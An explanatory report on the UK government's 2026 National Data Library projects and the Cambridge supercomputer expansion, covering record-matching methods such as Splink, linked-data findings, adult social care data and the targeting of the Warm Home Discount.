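# The UK government's 2026 public sector data projects and the sixfold expansion of the Cambridge supercomputer

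## What the government announced in January 2026

On 26 January 2026 the UK government announced five small projects to test whether public bodies could improve services by connecting the data they already hold, sometimes using artificial intelligence (AI). It also promised a sixfold increase in public supercomputing capacity at the University of Cambridge by that spring. Both announcements came in *Targeted energy bill support and simpler access to legal guidance*, a press release from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), then the ministry for technology policy and digital government. Ian Murray, the minister for digital government and data, presented the package as a way to get support to vulnerable people "without needless admin" and to give businesses tools for growth.

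The government calls the projects "kickstarters". Each is a small trial of a new way to connect or publish data. The trials are meant to inform later decisions and are not yet full services.

The Government Digital Service (GDS), the team behind the GOV.UK website, ran the projects with the departments and agencies that hold the data. GDS was part of DSIT at the time, but in July 2026 a new prime minister broke up DSIT and moved GDS to the culture department, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national agency that distributes public research funding, paid for part of the Cambridge expansion.

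The press release on GOV.UK is dated 26 January 2026 and lists no later update, so readers who see the announcement dated October 2026 can disregard that date. Under the rules in *Retire outdated content*, the site automatically labels most ministerial press releases as the work of a previous government after a change of prime minister, but the label does not mean that anything new has been announced. *Government plans to maximise public sector data* (2026), a summary by the technology trade body techUK, independently supports the January date, as it appeared on 27 January.

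### Where the projects came from

The five projects belong to the National Data Library (NDL), a programme to make the British state's vast number of datasets easier to find and use. A dataset is an organised collection of records on one subject, such as the households that receive a particular benefit or the temperature readings from a weather station.

Labour promised a National Data Library in its 2024 election manifesto, before the January 2025 action plan to which techUK traced the idea. The manifesto chapter *Kickstart economic growth* said the library would bring existing research programmes together and support "data-driven public services", with strong safeguards. That August, in *The new UK Government wants a National Data Library*, Gordon (2024) called the pledge a brilliant aspiration, provided that it had solid foundations. Emma Gordon directs ADR UK, a partnership that has worked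 since 2018 to give researchers secure access to government records.

DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) changed the emphasis, treating the library mainly as a source of material for AI. The entrepreneur Matt Clifford wrote the independent report at the new government's request, and DSIT published it on 13 January 2025. Six of its fifty recommendations concern the library. Clifford wanted the government to quickly identify at least five "high impact" public datasets that it would try to open to AI researchers and innovators. Other recommendations were to publish guidelines for releasing data in forms that AI can use, to shape what data the state collects, and to offer computing time together with access to data. In *AI Opportunities Action Plan: government response* (2025), DSIT agreed to all six in identical words, saying it would "explore" how to take each one forward and publish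 further details by summer 2025.

At the 2025 Spending Review, in which the Treasury set departments' budgets for several years, the library received over £100 million of the £1.9 billion for DSIT's digital priorities. These figures come from the UK government's *National Data Library* (2026), a progress update published on the same day as the press release. By the time of the update, DSIT had finished what it called the discovery phase, the research a government digital team does before building anything. Officials had surveyed public attitudes, assessed the existing data.gov.uk site, and studied how Denmark, Estonia, Singapore and the Netherlands use public sector data. They had also set up an advisory group of outside experts. Computer Weekly's *UK government’s National Data Library works up steam* dates the group to September 2025 and names its co-chairs as Sarah Hodgetts, who runs the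 library, and Dom Hallas of the Startup Coalition, a lobby group for young technology firms.

The public could not yet use the library. Alongside the projects, GDS opened a survey asking businesses, researchers and public bodies which data they wanted, with a deadline of 28 February. DSIT put off a fuller account of the library until spring 2026. The launch came in June, when the government began to turn data.gov.uk into what it called "a single trusted gateway" (quoted in Wray, *UK launches National Data Library with early years kickstarter project*).

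### The five projects

The press release and the progress update describe the same five projects in slightly different terms. Taken together, they come to this:

- On energy bills, the energy department (DESNZ), the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) and the tax authority (HMRC) would explore whether connecting information on earnings, benefits and energy use makes it easier to identify households that need support.
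- On health-related administration, public services would look at whether sharing information could spare disabled people and people with long-term conditions from giving the same details repeatedly, and so help them to stay in work or return to it.
- On adult social care, meaning help with daily life for adults who need it because of age, illness or disability, the Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC) would deliver a data platform named Get Adult Social Care Data for care providers, councils and researchers.
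- On law, the project would explore how to prepare authoritative legal data from the National Archives for use by AI systems, which might then give small and medium-sized firms affordable guidance on matters such as employment contracts.
- On weather, researchers would test how to convert data from the Met Office, the national weather service, into formats that suit AI tools, so that firms and councils could judge how local conditions might affect them.

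The press release also covered a pilot of the Creative Content Exchange, a planned marketplace for licensing digitised cultural material, with twelve museums, archives and other institutions. The exchange is not one of the five projects.

AI is less central to the list than the publicity might suggest. It is the stated purpose of the legal and weather projects, but it does not appear in the descriptions of the energy and health projects, which aim to get several public bodies to combine what they know about the same person or household. The projects therefore face different obstacles. A test based on people's earnings and benefits raises questions of privacy and legal authority that rainfall figures do not.

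It is mostly a coincidence that there are five projects and that Clifford had asked for five high-impact datasets, though techUK set the two side by side in its summary. Clifford wanted datasets that outside researchers and companies could use to build AI, and nothing in the plans for the energy project would give them household records. In *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), a progress report from the same month, DSIT said it had met 38 of the plan's 50 actions. Among the high-impact public datasets it had "begun to unlock", it listed a planned health data service for researchers and a store of curriculum material for educational AI, but none of the five projects. The projects fit the manifesto's version of the library, with its interest in public services, at least as well as they fit the action plan's.

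### The supercomputer promise

A supercomputer links many processors so that they can work on a single problem together. Some supercomputers use only central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips in ordinary computers. The University of Edinburgh's *‘Step-change’ for UK’s digital horsepower* recommends CPU-only machines for general-purpose work and describes graphics processing units (GPUs) as accelerators for very large calculations. A GPU performs thousands of similar calculations at the same time. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images on screens, but AI supercomputers rely on them because training an AI model takes the same kind of repetitive arithmetic in enormous quantities. Officials call this kind of processing capacity "compute".

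Cambridge already had an AI supercomputer, Dawn. It is part of the AI Research Resource (AIRR), a national programme that gives British researchers, small firms and start-ups free access to such machines.

The government said in the body of its press release that the new money would raise compute capacity at Cambridge sixfold "by Spring of this year". The subheading said only that "supercomputing capacity" would increase sixfold, which could be read as referring to the whole country. The promise did not cover Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol that is also part of the AIRR. For the country as a whole, the government had a different target, also from Clifford's plan, of expanding the AIRR at least twentyfold by 2030.

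The timing was also loose. In a companion release, *Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful*, the UK government repeated the spring deadline but added that the extra power would arrive "as early as Spring 2026", which gives the earliest date, not the latest. DSIT wrote in its progress report that the government "will also procure" the increase, suggesting that the purchase had yet to happen, although the companion release already named the suppliers: AMD for the chips, Dell for the servers and a British firm, StackHPC, for software. The government did not specify in either release what unit it had used to measure the sixfold rise.

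### Launched, funded and hoped for

The announcement covered work that had begun, plans that had funding and plans that might happen one day, and press coverage did not always distinguish between them. The government said that five projects "have launched", but Computer Weekly reported that DSIT "has run five projects", as if they had finished.

The UK government mostly launched tests, which it described more carefully in its progress update than in its press release. In the press release, it described the energy project as bringing data together "so those who need energy bill support most, get it". In the update, it wrote that the project would "explore whether" connecting the data could make such households easier to identify. For social care, it wrote in the press release that a platform "will support" researchers and the NHS, but in the update it described a test of whether a digital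 service might help, adding "if this proves workable". Where the two documents differ, the update is the better guide to what officials had committed to.

The social care project was already more than a test when the government announced it. DHSC's own team had been developing the service, Get Adult Social Care Data, since at least 2024. According to DHSC (2026), it passed its alpha assessment on 26 September 2024, sixteen months before the announcement. In an alpha, a government team tries out prototypes, and a panel then checks the work against the fourteen points of the government's service standard. The team had spoken to 80 users and was considering a trial in which a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, would write plain summaries of the figures. The panel passed the service on all fourteen points but noted that nobody had yet tested whether people with disabilities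 could use it.

Care providers had also heard about the service before the press did. VODG's *Get the Insights you Need to Plan and Grow Your Care Services* (2025), a notice of 17 December from a membership body for disability charities, told them to expect an invitation on 6 January and early access from 28 January. The platform would let a care home compare its bed occupancy with the local average, for example, or see which services were in demand nearby. Its first outside users were due two days after the government's announcement. The service was therefore already planned when the government labelled it a kickstarter, though the label may have brought it extra help from GDS.

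The only new sum in the press release was £16 million from DSIT for the AIRR's capacity at Cambridge. The sixfold increase depended on combining this with a new National Compute Resource, one of a set of research computers that UKRI funds at several universities. *Gov grants £36m to Cambridge supercomputer*, a report in the Cambridge student newspaper Varsity, puts UKRI's share at £20 million, which brings the total to the £36 million in the companion release. The five data projects had no published budget of their own. They came under the library's allocation of over £100 million, and neither the press release nor the update gives their share. Outsiders therefore cannot compare a project's cost with its results.

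The government presented the benefits to the public as possibilities. People "could receive the help they are entitled to without lengthy admin", and the projects "could deliver" better-targeted help with bills. The striking figures in the update all measure existing problems, not what the projects would achieve. More than one household in ten needs support to pay its energy bills. People with long-term conditions and disabilities spend the equivalent of nine working days a year on health-related administration. In 2024 more than a fifth of British businesses reported losing money to storms and severe weather. Smaller firms, by the government's account, lose £13.6 billion a year by failing to deal with legal issues such as contracts and disputes. These problems are a reasonable argument for trying something, but the government did not estimate how much of that £13.6 billion a better supply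 of legal data would save.

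## What it means to join up public sector data

Officials use "joining up" for at least four operations. A public body can send a copy of its records to another body, match its records with someone else's to build a linked dataset, answer a single question about one person, or publish statistics that combine many people's records. A method that suits one kickstarter project can be useless for another.

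### Copies, links, queries and statistics

The simplest way to join up data is to copy it. One public body sends records to another, which stores them in its own system. According to the UK government's roadmap for digital government, the culture department (DCMS) launched a platform in April 2025 through which public bodies routinely send it data, such as where in the country grants go. A recipient gets the full detail, but its copy starts to go out of date as soon as it arrives, and a second organisation has to keep the records safe.

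Linking goes further, because analysts work out which records in two or more datasets belong to the same person and combine them in a new dataset. They usually remove the names before anyone studies it. A linked dataset can show things that no single body's records could, such as how many people become homeless after leaving prison.

A query concerns one person and gets a short answer. Most English pharmacies make such queries every day. As Community Pharmacy England's *Real Time Exemption Checking (RTEC)* (2018) explains, the pharmacy's software automatically checks whether a patient has a known exemption from prescription charges. If it finds one, the patient does not have to fill in a declaration; otherwise, the usual process applies. NHSBSA's *Real Time Exemption Checking* sets out that the answer comes from records at the NHS Business Services Authority (NHSBSA) and DWP, the benefits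 department, but the pharmacist does not need to see the benefit record behind it. Councils check entitlement to free school meals in a similar way, by entering a parent's name, date of birth and National Insurance number into a service run by DfE, the education department.

In *Adult social care client level data, England*, the Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC) uses councils' records of individual people to publish quarterly group-level statistics on care assessments and long-term support.

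These categories can overlap. An agency that asked DWP every night whether each adult in a town received a benefit would soon have its own copy of the town's benefit list without being sent a file. A query also depends on matching, because whoever answers it must first find the right record. NHSBSA's *Prescriptions and Dental Exemption check* describes how staff handle a patient's signed declaration that the pharmacy check could not confirm. They search NHSBSA's own databases using the patient's NHS number, other personal details or both. If they find no valid certificate, they check with DWP.

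### How data matching works

Data matching means deciding whether records in two datasets refer to the same person, household or property. This is difficult because public bodies do not all use the same reliable number for each person. They have to rely on names, birth dates and addresses, but people change their names and move house, and clerks make typing errors.

The criminal justice system in England and Wales has this problem on a large scale, and the Ministry of Justice wrote Splink, a free, open-source program, to deal with it. The ministry's *Splink Master Record*, a public account of the tool, describes the process in enough detail to follow it from the start.

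Analysts begin by cleaning the data. They put names into capitals, standardise punctuation, remove invalid postcodes and write every birth date in the same format. Without this step a computer could treat "O'Brien" and "OBRIEN" as different surnames.

They then narrow down the pairs to compare. One magistrates' court system held 19.6 million records and the probation system 2.4 million, including any duplicates. Pairing every record in one with every record in the other would produce about 47 trillion pairs, nearly all of them records of different people. Matching programs therefore use "blocking", which means they examine only pairs that already agree on something, such as a birth date, or a surname and part of a postcode. Blocking can miss true matches. If a woman marries, moves house and has her birth date mistyped, her old and new records may never be compared. Analysts reduce this risk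 by using several blocking rules.

The program compares the records in each remaining pair field by field. It can treat a near match, such as "Jon" and "John", differently from a clear mismatch.

The next step is to decide how much each agreement or disagreement should count. Splink uses the Fellegi-Sunter model, named after two statisticians, which relies on two probabilities for each field. The first, *m*, is the chance of seeing a given result, such as the same birth date, when two records do belong to the same person. It mostly reflects the quality of the data. The second, *u*, is the chance of seeing that result when the records belong to different people, so it measures coincidence. The match weight combines them:

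M = log₂(λ / (1 − λ)) + Σ log₂(m / u)

Here λ is the probability that any two records match before their fields are compared, and Σ adds up the results for all the fields. Each extra point of weight doubles the odds of a match. A total weight of M corresponds to a match probability of 2ᴹ / (1 + 2ᴹ).

The Ministry of Justice's *The Fellegi-Sunter model* suggests plausible values. Two records of the same person might show the same birth date 98% of the time, while two strangers from a population spanning thirty years of age would share one about one time in 10,000. Agreement on birth date is therefore worth log₂(0.98 / 0.0001), or about 13.3 points. Agreement on sex is worth at most about one point, because half of all strangers also agree on it.

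The same guide works through a pair of records in which the forename, surname and email address count in favour of a match, while the birth date and city count against it:

| Evidence | Weight |
|---|---|
| Starting point, before comparing any field | −6.67 |
| Forename | +4.74 |
| Surname | +6.49 |
| Date of birth | −1.97 |
| City | −1.12 |
| Email address | +8.00 |
| Total (from unrounded figures) | 9.48 |

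The odds start at about 100 to 1 against a match and end at about 700 to 1 in favour, a probability of 99.9%. Much of that confidence comes from the email address. If one record had no email address and the program ignored that field, the total would fall to 1.48 and the probability to about 74%.

If a father and son had the same name and shared a family email account, and the son had moved to another city, their records would produce the same pattern of evidence as in this example. The model would wrongly merge them into one person with high confidence, because it adds up the weights as if the fields were independent, although surnames and email accounts often go together in families.

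### Choosing a threshold

Finally, someone has to choose the score above which the program treats two records as the same person. This choice matters for pairs with intermediate scores. Real World Data Science's *Deduplicating and linking large datasets using Splink* (2023) treats an example pair with a match probability of 94% as unusually ambiguous, since most pairs score very close to 0 or 1.

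Suppose that a matching exercise leaves 5,000 doubtful pairs, with 1,000 at each of five scores, and that the model's probabilities are accurate. About 4,140 of the pairs would be true matches. Moving the threshold would have these effects:

| Lowest score accepted | Probability at that score | False matches accepted | True matches missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 99% | 10 | 3,150 |
| 4 | 95% | 60 | 2,200 |
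| 3 | 90% | 160 | 1,300 |
| 2 | 80% | 360 | 500 |
| 0 | 50% | 860 | 0 |

Lowering the threshold from 7 to 4 recovers 950 true matches and adds 50 false ones. Lowering it from 2 to 0 recovers 500 true matches and adds 500 false ones. Better data would reduce both missed matches and false ones, but with the same records and model, reducing one increases the other.

The right threshold depends on the consequences of an error. If the pharmacy check misses a patient's exemption, the patient fills in a form, but attaching a stranger's probation record to a defendant in court could do much more harm. When an error could be serious, a department can use the program to decide the clear cases and send the doubtful ones to a person. The Ministry of Justice does something like this in some of its systems, where Splink produces a list of possible matches and a member of staff makes the final decision.

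### Splink's missing error rate

The Ministry built Splink because the existing free packages it tested could not handle the tens or hundreds of millions of records that government departments hold. Its analysts had previously linked records with fixed rules, such as requiring an exact match on certain fields, and could wait up to a year for results. Splink now refreshes their linked data every week. Court staff use it to find the probation records of people coming to court. A pilot in Essex combines matching, copying and querying. Splink identifies the police reference numbers of people on probation, and the Ministry sends these to the police each day to find out whether any of them have been arrested.

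The *Splink Master Record* gives no error rate because, the Ministry of Justice explains, nobody has a list of correct answers to check against. Staff label a sample of pairs by hand, but they cannot always be certain, and the results vary with who does the labelling. The department therefore treats its accuracy measures as only "a rough guide". It believes Splink makes fewer errors than earlier methods, which is plausible, since fixed rules tend to miss many true matches. But outsiders cannot tell how large the improvement is without a published figure.

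A single accuracy figure would have limited value. The Ministry acknowledges that matching may work less well for some groups, for instance if clerks mistype their names more often or leave more gaps in their records, and an average would hide this. A figure for prison and court data also would not apply to benefits or energy accounts, where the fields and the quality of the records differ, so any kickstarter that matches people's records will have to measure its own errors.

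### What linked data has achieved

Better Outcomes through Linked Data (BOLD), a programme led by the Ministry of Justice that predates the kickstarters, provides the best evidence for the value of linking. It connects records on offenders, victims of crime, homeless people and people who misuse drugs or alcohol. In its January update, the UK government listed BOLD among the data projects already delivering. By March 2026 it had completed 36 linking projects with 16 organisations, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Better Outcomes through Linked Data (BOLD)* (2026).

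In one project, analysts combined homelessness records from about fifty councils with data from central government. About a third of the repeat homelessness cases they identified came to light only because the data was linked. Without linked records, a family that asks one council for help and later another can look like a new case both times.

Another project compared court orders with treatment records and found that around 60% of offenders whose community sentences required drug or alcohol treatment did not appear to have attended it. A third project linked prison and probation data with benefit records and estimated that about 193,000 children a year have a parent who is in prison or is sent there.

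BOLD analysts also worked on a national study of suicide that linked deaths to treatment records. Of the 5,720 people in England and Wales whose deaths by suicide were registered in the year to September 2022, 8% had used drug or alcohol services in the twelve months before they died. In England, the rate was 119 deaths for every 100,000 people in treatment, more than ten times the rate in the general population. People who need treatment are often already in serious difficulty, so the higher rate does not show that treatment raises the risk.

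Matching errors could bias some of these findings. If the program failed to connect an offender with his treatment record, he would look like someone who never turned up, so missed matches inflate the 60%. False matches distort the homelessness figure by turning two households that each sought help once into one household that sought it twice. The Ministry gives no margin of error for either number on its page. Both gaps are large, so matching errors are unlikely to explain them entirely, but the exact percentages deserve some caution.

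It is harder to establish whether BOLD has improved anyone's life. The Ministry of Justice reports that the treatment findings have prompted several changes in policy and practice, and that it is working with the education department to direct early support to children with a parent in prison. It also estimates that cutting homelessness by 1% could save the government up to £30 million a year, but does not claim that BOLD has achieved such a cut.

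Analysts using BOLD's research datasets work with de-identified data, so they can discover that many people are missing treatment but cannot use the dataset to contact them. A separate BOLD prototype, piloted in one probation unit, covers named individuals. It shows the officer handling a case information from the police, prisons and probation on one screen. A BOLD Partnership has since replaced the programme and plans to work on youth justice, health and prevention over the next three years.

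### The health administration project

The kickstarter on health administration requires current information about named people. A research dataset with names removed would not spare a person with rheumatoid arthritis from having to explain her condition to her GP, her employer and a benefits office.

As evidence of the problem, the government says that disabled people and those with long-term conditions spend nine working days a year on health-related administration. A week before the announcement, GDS's *Helping people with health and work* (2026) gave the figure more cautiously, as "up to" nine days, and named the study it came from.

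That study, *Everyday Administrative Burdens and Inequality* (Martin, Delaney and Doyle, 2022), surveyed 2,243 British adults online in July 2021. It asked half of them about administrative tasks on the previous day and the other half about the previous month. The 958 people who had done any health administration spent an average of 11.9 minutes a day on it. Over a year that comes to about 72 hours, or nine eight-hour days, which is almost certainly the basis for the government's figure.

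If so, the figure covers anyone who had done a health-related task, including a healthy person booking a single appointment, and not specifically the people the government applied it to. It probably also overstates the yearly total, since someone who spent twelve minutes on the phone to a surgery yesterday is unlikely to do so every day. Averaged over everyone in the survey, health administration took 5.1 minutes a day, or about four working days a year.

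Nine days may be too low, however, for people who are ill. Martin and colleagues found that among those who did health administration, people in bad physical or mental health spent about seven minutes a day more on it than others. By the same rough arithmetic, those under 65 with no money troubles would spend around thirteen days a year on it. The burden on people with long-term conditions could therefore be higher or lower than the official figure. The survey also counted every kind of health task, from finding a specialist to applying for benefits, and did not separate out time spent repeating information, so it cannot be used to estimate how many of the nine days better data sharing would save.

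The study's experiment offers better support for the project. The researchers asked people to imagine claiming a one-off government payment worth a week's income. Those who faced a ten-page form and an in-person appointment rated their likelihood of applying almost a point lower on a five-point scale than those who faced a short form. The prospect of an unpleasant phone call with an official also put people off, and had a significantly larger effect on those in bad health. The choices were hypothetical, but the results fit the government's argument that paperwork keeps people from getting help they are entitled to.

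GDS had already tested one response with an NHS team in South Tyneside. When a physiotherapist at a GP surgery gave a patient a fit note, which tells an employer how illness affects someone's ability to work, the patient received a text with a link to an online tool. The tool explained fit notes, sick pay, returning to work and available support. Volunteers from a national arthritis charity also tried it. Patients found it helpful, particularly on sick pay and benefits, and GDS concluded that plain language and good timing make a big difference.

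It was a sensible experiment, but by GDS's account it did not test joined-up data. The fit note triggered a message, and the patient then read general information. GDS does not describe any service retrieving a patient's details from another to save her repeating them. Nor did it report how many patients took part or whether any stayed in work as a result. Its account presents data sharing as a lesson for the future, "essential but needs care". GDS does not appear to have published any results from the kickstarter since January.

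If a council wants to know whether someone receives a disability benefit, the natural method is a query, which DWP can answer yes or no, much as it does for pharmacies. Many of the questions that ill people have to answer repeatedly are harder to settle this way. An employer may want to know whether an employee can stand for an hour, and if the employee's condition comes and goes, last year's answer could be wrong. For those questions, services would have to pass on fuller records and let patients see and correct them, which is a much bigger undertaking than checking an exemption.

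### Get Adult Social Care Data

Combined statistics are the right tool for planning care across a whole area. A council deciding how many care home places to pay for needs to know how many older people live nearby, how many beds are empty and how demand is changing. It does not need names, and figures that are three months old are usually recent enough.

DHSC's Get Adult Social Care Data takes this approach, drawing on several data sources to show local, regional and national figures. Unlike the health project, it has produced something people can use. DHSC's *Terms of use* (2026), first published on 19 February and last updated on 27 August, describes a working service that people sign in to through GOV.UK One Login. The service was still a beta, a version released for testing, and DHSC offered it without any guarantee.

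In August it was also open to fewer people than the announcement had implied. The announcement promised support for researchers and the NHS, and DHSC's earlier assessment listed academic researchers among the main users, but the August terms limited access to registered care providers and council officers. Some of those left out may get access later, but seven months after the announcement it had not yet delivered the planned benefit to research.

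The service also includes information that does not count as published statistics. DHSC gives everything it shows one of three labels. Users may share public data with anyone and may decide what to do with their own organisation's figures. Other information is for internal management only, and under the terms, users may not pass it on or enter it into public AI tools that might train on it. Much of the service's value could lie in this restricted material, since the public data is already available elsewhere.

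Combined figures can still reveal a single provider's data. If a town has two care homes of the same size and the local average occupancy is 80%, the manager of a home that is 90% full can work out that the other is 70% full. DHSC promises never to share one provider's own data with another, and a service of this kind must hide or merge the figures for very small groups to keep that promise.

### A common way to identify people and places

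Many of the difficulties with matching come from the lack of shared identifiers. In the Fellegi-Sunter model, a perfect identifier would have an *m* of 1 and a *u* of 0, meaning that each person would have the same number in every record and no two people would share one. That number would be enough to match records without comparing surnames and postcodes.

GDS has since begun to work on this. In *Connecting data to enable modern digital government*, Durkee, Gaydhani and Richards (2026) describe a year of research into what they call foundational data, the basic facts that many services rely on, such as who someone is or where a property is. They want government to adopt "reference spines", shared ways of confirming that different systems refer to the same person, organisation or place. They reject a single central database, and each body would keep managing its own records.

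Shared identifiers are most developed for places. Every property can already have a Unique Property Reference Number, though public bodies do not use it consistently. Durkee and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for organisations, and similar problems with information about people. GDS has published an early version of a Person Data Standard for comment, and the team's findings are due to inform a government data roadmap in autumn 2026. The Ministry of Justice is testing a single identifier for each person, but only across the criminal courts, prisons and probation, and is using Splink to match the records.

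Even if every public body used the property number correctly, it would identify a building, not the people in it. Two families may share a house, and tenants may change while the number stays the same. An official trying to work out which households cannot afford their energy bills would still have to find out who lives at each address.

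## Finding households that need help with energy bills

The energy kickstarter would combine data on a household's earnings, benefits and energy use, because no single department holds all of it. In July 2026 Ian Murray wrote to a committee of MPs about the project, calling it the "Household Income Kickstarter", according to the summary in Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence to Minister for Digital Government and Data* (2026). The name fits because the existing support schemes have the least information about income.

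### What the three departments know

DWP, the benefits department, has records of who receives which benefit. It also has information on the income and savings of people who claim means-tested benefits, because those benefits depend on both. HMRC, the tax authority, has records of what employers pay their staff and what people declare on their tax returns. DESNZ, the energy department, is responsible for energy bill support and is presumably the source of the energy use data, though the government has not said exactly which datasets the project would connect.

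Suppose a couple with two children rent an old terraced house. Only one parent works, earning £22,000 a year. The couple have never claimed Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age, so they aren't on DWP's list of claimants. A combined record would show one modest wage, no benefits and high gas use. Officials could then give the family a discount on their energy bills, or write to suggest that they claim Universal Credit.

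Other households would be harder to judge. *Billing me softly* (Brewer, Clegg and Marshall, 2026), a paper from the Resolution Foundation think tank, points out that HMRC's up-to-date payroll data leaves out income from self-employment, rent, savings and dividends. A retired man with a small pension and £200,000 in the bank could therefore look poor. If he has never claimed a means-tested benefit, DWP won't have asked about his savings.

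Officials have only partial information about people's health. Receiving a disability benefit shows that a condition affects someone's daily life, but not whether they run medical equipment all night or fall ill in a cold room.

Officials would also have to find out who lives at each address and decide whose income counts. An energy meter usually serves a whole property, while the benefit system assesses a "benefit unit", which is a single adult or a couple, with any dependent children. Three friends sharing a house are therefore three benefit units with one gas bill. If a woman on Pension Credit lives with a son who earns £40,000, officials using an income test would have to decide whether to count his wages as hers. Even with perfect records, suppliers would have no account to credit for tenants who pay for energy through their rent, or for homes on heat networks, which pipe in hot water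 from a shared source.

### Four groups that only partly overlap

Households "in need", households "struggling" and households in fuel poverty are different groups, though the government has talked about them as if they were much the same. A scheme that finds one group well can do badly at finding another.

People on means-tested benefits are the easiest group to identify. About 8.3 million households in Great Britain receive a benefit that can qualify them for help with energy bills, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's assessment of the main discount scheme, *Continuing the Warm Home Discount 2026-2031* (2026).

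Brewer and colleagues show from a large official survey of family finances that most households in the poorer half of the population receive no means-tested benefit. Some earn slightly too much to qualify, and others are eligible but do not claim.

Fuel poverty has a legal meaning, which differs between the nations. In England a household is fuel poor if it meets two conditions:

- Its home has an energy efficiency rating of band D or below, on a scale where A is best.
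- After paying what it would cost to heat the home properly, the household would have an income below the official poverty line.

In Wales, a household is fuel poor if it would need to spend more than 10% of its income to keep the home warm, whatever the home's efficiency rating. For older or disabled people, warm means 23°C in the living room for sixteen hours a day. Scotland also uses a 10% threshold, but it measures income after housing costs and requires that the money left over be too little for an acceptable standard of living. A poor family that lives in a band C house and would need to spend 12% of its income on energy is fuel poor in Wrexham, Wales, but not a few miles away in Chester, England.

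All three definitions are based on what a household would need to spend on energy, which may be far more than it does spend. A pensioner who sits in a coat with the heating off has a low bill but can still be fuel poor.

Households with high energy needs are another group. They include large families, people with certain medical conditions and people in draughty homes, and some of them are comfortably off.

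### How the Warm Home Discount finds people

The Warm Home Discount takes £150 off a household's electricity bill each winter. It began in 2011, and the government has extended it to 2031. Energy customers, including those who receive the discount, pay for it through a levy of about £39 a year on a typical household with gas and electricity.

A household in England or Wales qualifies for the Warm Home Discount in winter 2026-27 if someone receives Universal Credit, Pension Credit, Housing Benefit or one of three older means-tested benefits. That person or their partner must also be named on the electricity bill, and the supplier must belong to the scheme. Octopus Energy's customer guide, *The Warm Home Discount*, gives 23 August 2026 as the date on which people had to meet these conditions, and says the credit will arrive before 31 March 2027. Someone who lost their job in September and then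 claimed Universal Credit therefore has to wait until next year.

Most recipients don't have to do anything to get help with their energy bills. The government matches the Department for Work and Pensions' benefit records with energy suppliers' customer records, then tells each supplier which customers to pay. If it can't match a claimant to an energy account, it sends them a letter with a helpline number.

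Scotland has relied on applications much more than England has, but this winter its system moves closer to England's. The government expects about 345,000 Scottish households to receive the discount automatically, including everyone on Pension Credit. Others must still apply to their supplier, which has a limited number of discounts. A working parent on Universal Credit whose child has no disability would get the discount automatically in Carlisle but would have to apply for it in Glasgow.

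Last winter 5.52 million households received the discount through the main part of the scheme, according to the official *Warm Home Discount statistics, 2025 to 2026* (2026). About 190,000 more probably received it through Scottish applications. The government expects a similar total, about 5.9 million, this winter.

Of the 5.52 million households that received the money, 96% were paid automatically and 224,000 were paid after calling the helpline. The 96% covers only households that were paid, so it does not show how many the matching missed. DESNZ expects about 2.4 million of the 8.3 million households on qualifying benefits not to receive the money. Many of them fail the rule about the name on the bill, but others miss out because the matching fails. The department does not give separate figures for the two groups, so its assessment does not show how many of the 2.4 million better data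 would help.

### Why the government dropped the heating test

Until winter 2024-25, most claimants in England and Wales also had to live in a home that was expensive to heat, though pensioners on the guaranteed part of Pension Credit were exempt. Officials estimated each property's heating costs from its age, type and floor area, as the Social Market Foundation's *Fixing the roof while the sun shines* (2024) explains. They did not inspect homes or look at bills.

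Two 1930s semis can match on all three facts and still have very different heating costs if only one has insulated walls. The test also tended to exclude small homes, whatever their condition, and families on the same benefit could get different results because of the shape of their building.

In June 2025 the government confirmed that it would drop the test so that everyone on a qualifying benefit could get the discount. The number of recipients rose by 71% in a single winter. Households in flats went from being among the least likely to receive the discount to among the most likely, at 25%, and almost half of all households in social housing now receive it.

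The change helped more fuel-poor households but made the scheme less precise, because many of the new recipients live in fairly energy-efficient homes. The energy project would bring energy data back into targeting soon after ministers removed it. It could use better data this time, such as actual consumption, though that also has problems.

### Two rules and a thousand households

A scheme makes an exclusion error when it misses a household that should get support, and an inclusion error when it supports a household outside the intended group. Officials usually report how well a scheme avoids these errors. "Coverage" is the share of the intended group that gets the money, and the "hit rate" is the share of recipients who belong to that group.

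DESNZ estimates that 45% of fuel-poor households get the discount and that 27% of the households that get it are fuel poor, using England's definition of fuel poverty. The estimates come from the English Housing Survey, scaled up to Great Britain. By these estimates, out of 1,000 typical households, about 120 are fuel poor and 200 get the discount, but only 54 are in both groups.

A hypothetical second rule pays households if their recorded income is low and their energy use is high. The table divides the same 1,000 households by how the two rules would treat them. The totals for the current discount follow from the official estimates, but the split by energy use and the figures for the second rule are invented.

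| Type of household | Fuel poor | Not fuel poor | Benefits-only rule | Income-and-use rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gets the discount now, high energy use | 34 | 50 | Pays | Pays |
| Gets the discount now, low energy use | 20 | 96 | Pays | Does not pay |
| Misses the discount now, low recorded income, high energy use | 40 | 50 | Does not pay | Pays |
| Everyone else | 26 | 684 | Does not pay | Does not pay |
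| Total | 120 | 880 | 200 paid | 174 paid |

The table below shows what would result from paying £150 per household, excluding administration costs. The third column shows the results of paying every household that passes either test, and the last shows the results of paying all households.

| | Benefits only | Income and use | Either test | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel-poor households paid | 54 | 74 | 94 | 120 |
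| Exclusion errors | 66 | 46 | 26 | 0 |
| Inclusion errors | 146 | 100 | 196 | 880 |
| Coverage | 45% | 62% | 78% | 100% |
| Hit rate | 27% | 43% | 32% | 12% |
| Cost | £30,000 | £26,100 | £43,500 | £150,000 |

On these figures, the income-and-use rule is better on every measure. It finds 20 more fuel-poor households and costs £3,900 less. But the totals don't show that 20 fuel-poor households that get £150 today would lose it because their energy use is low. Some of them live in small flats, and others have turned the heating off to save money.

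The new rule would also lose its advantage if another 20 of the 74 fuel-poor households cut their heating enough to fall below the usage limit. It would then find 54, the same number as the old rule. That could easily happen in a winter of high prices, when the scheme would matter most.

Paying everyone who passes either test means no current recipient loses the payment. But it costs 45% more than the current rule, and most of the extra recipients are not fuel poor.

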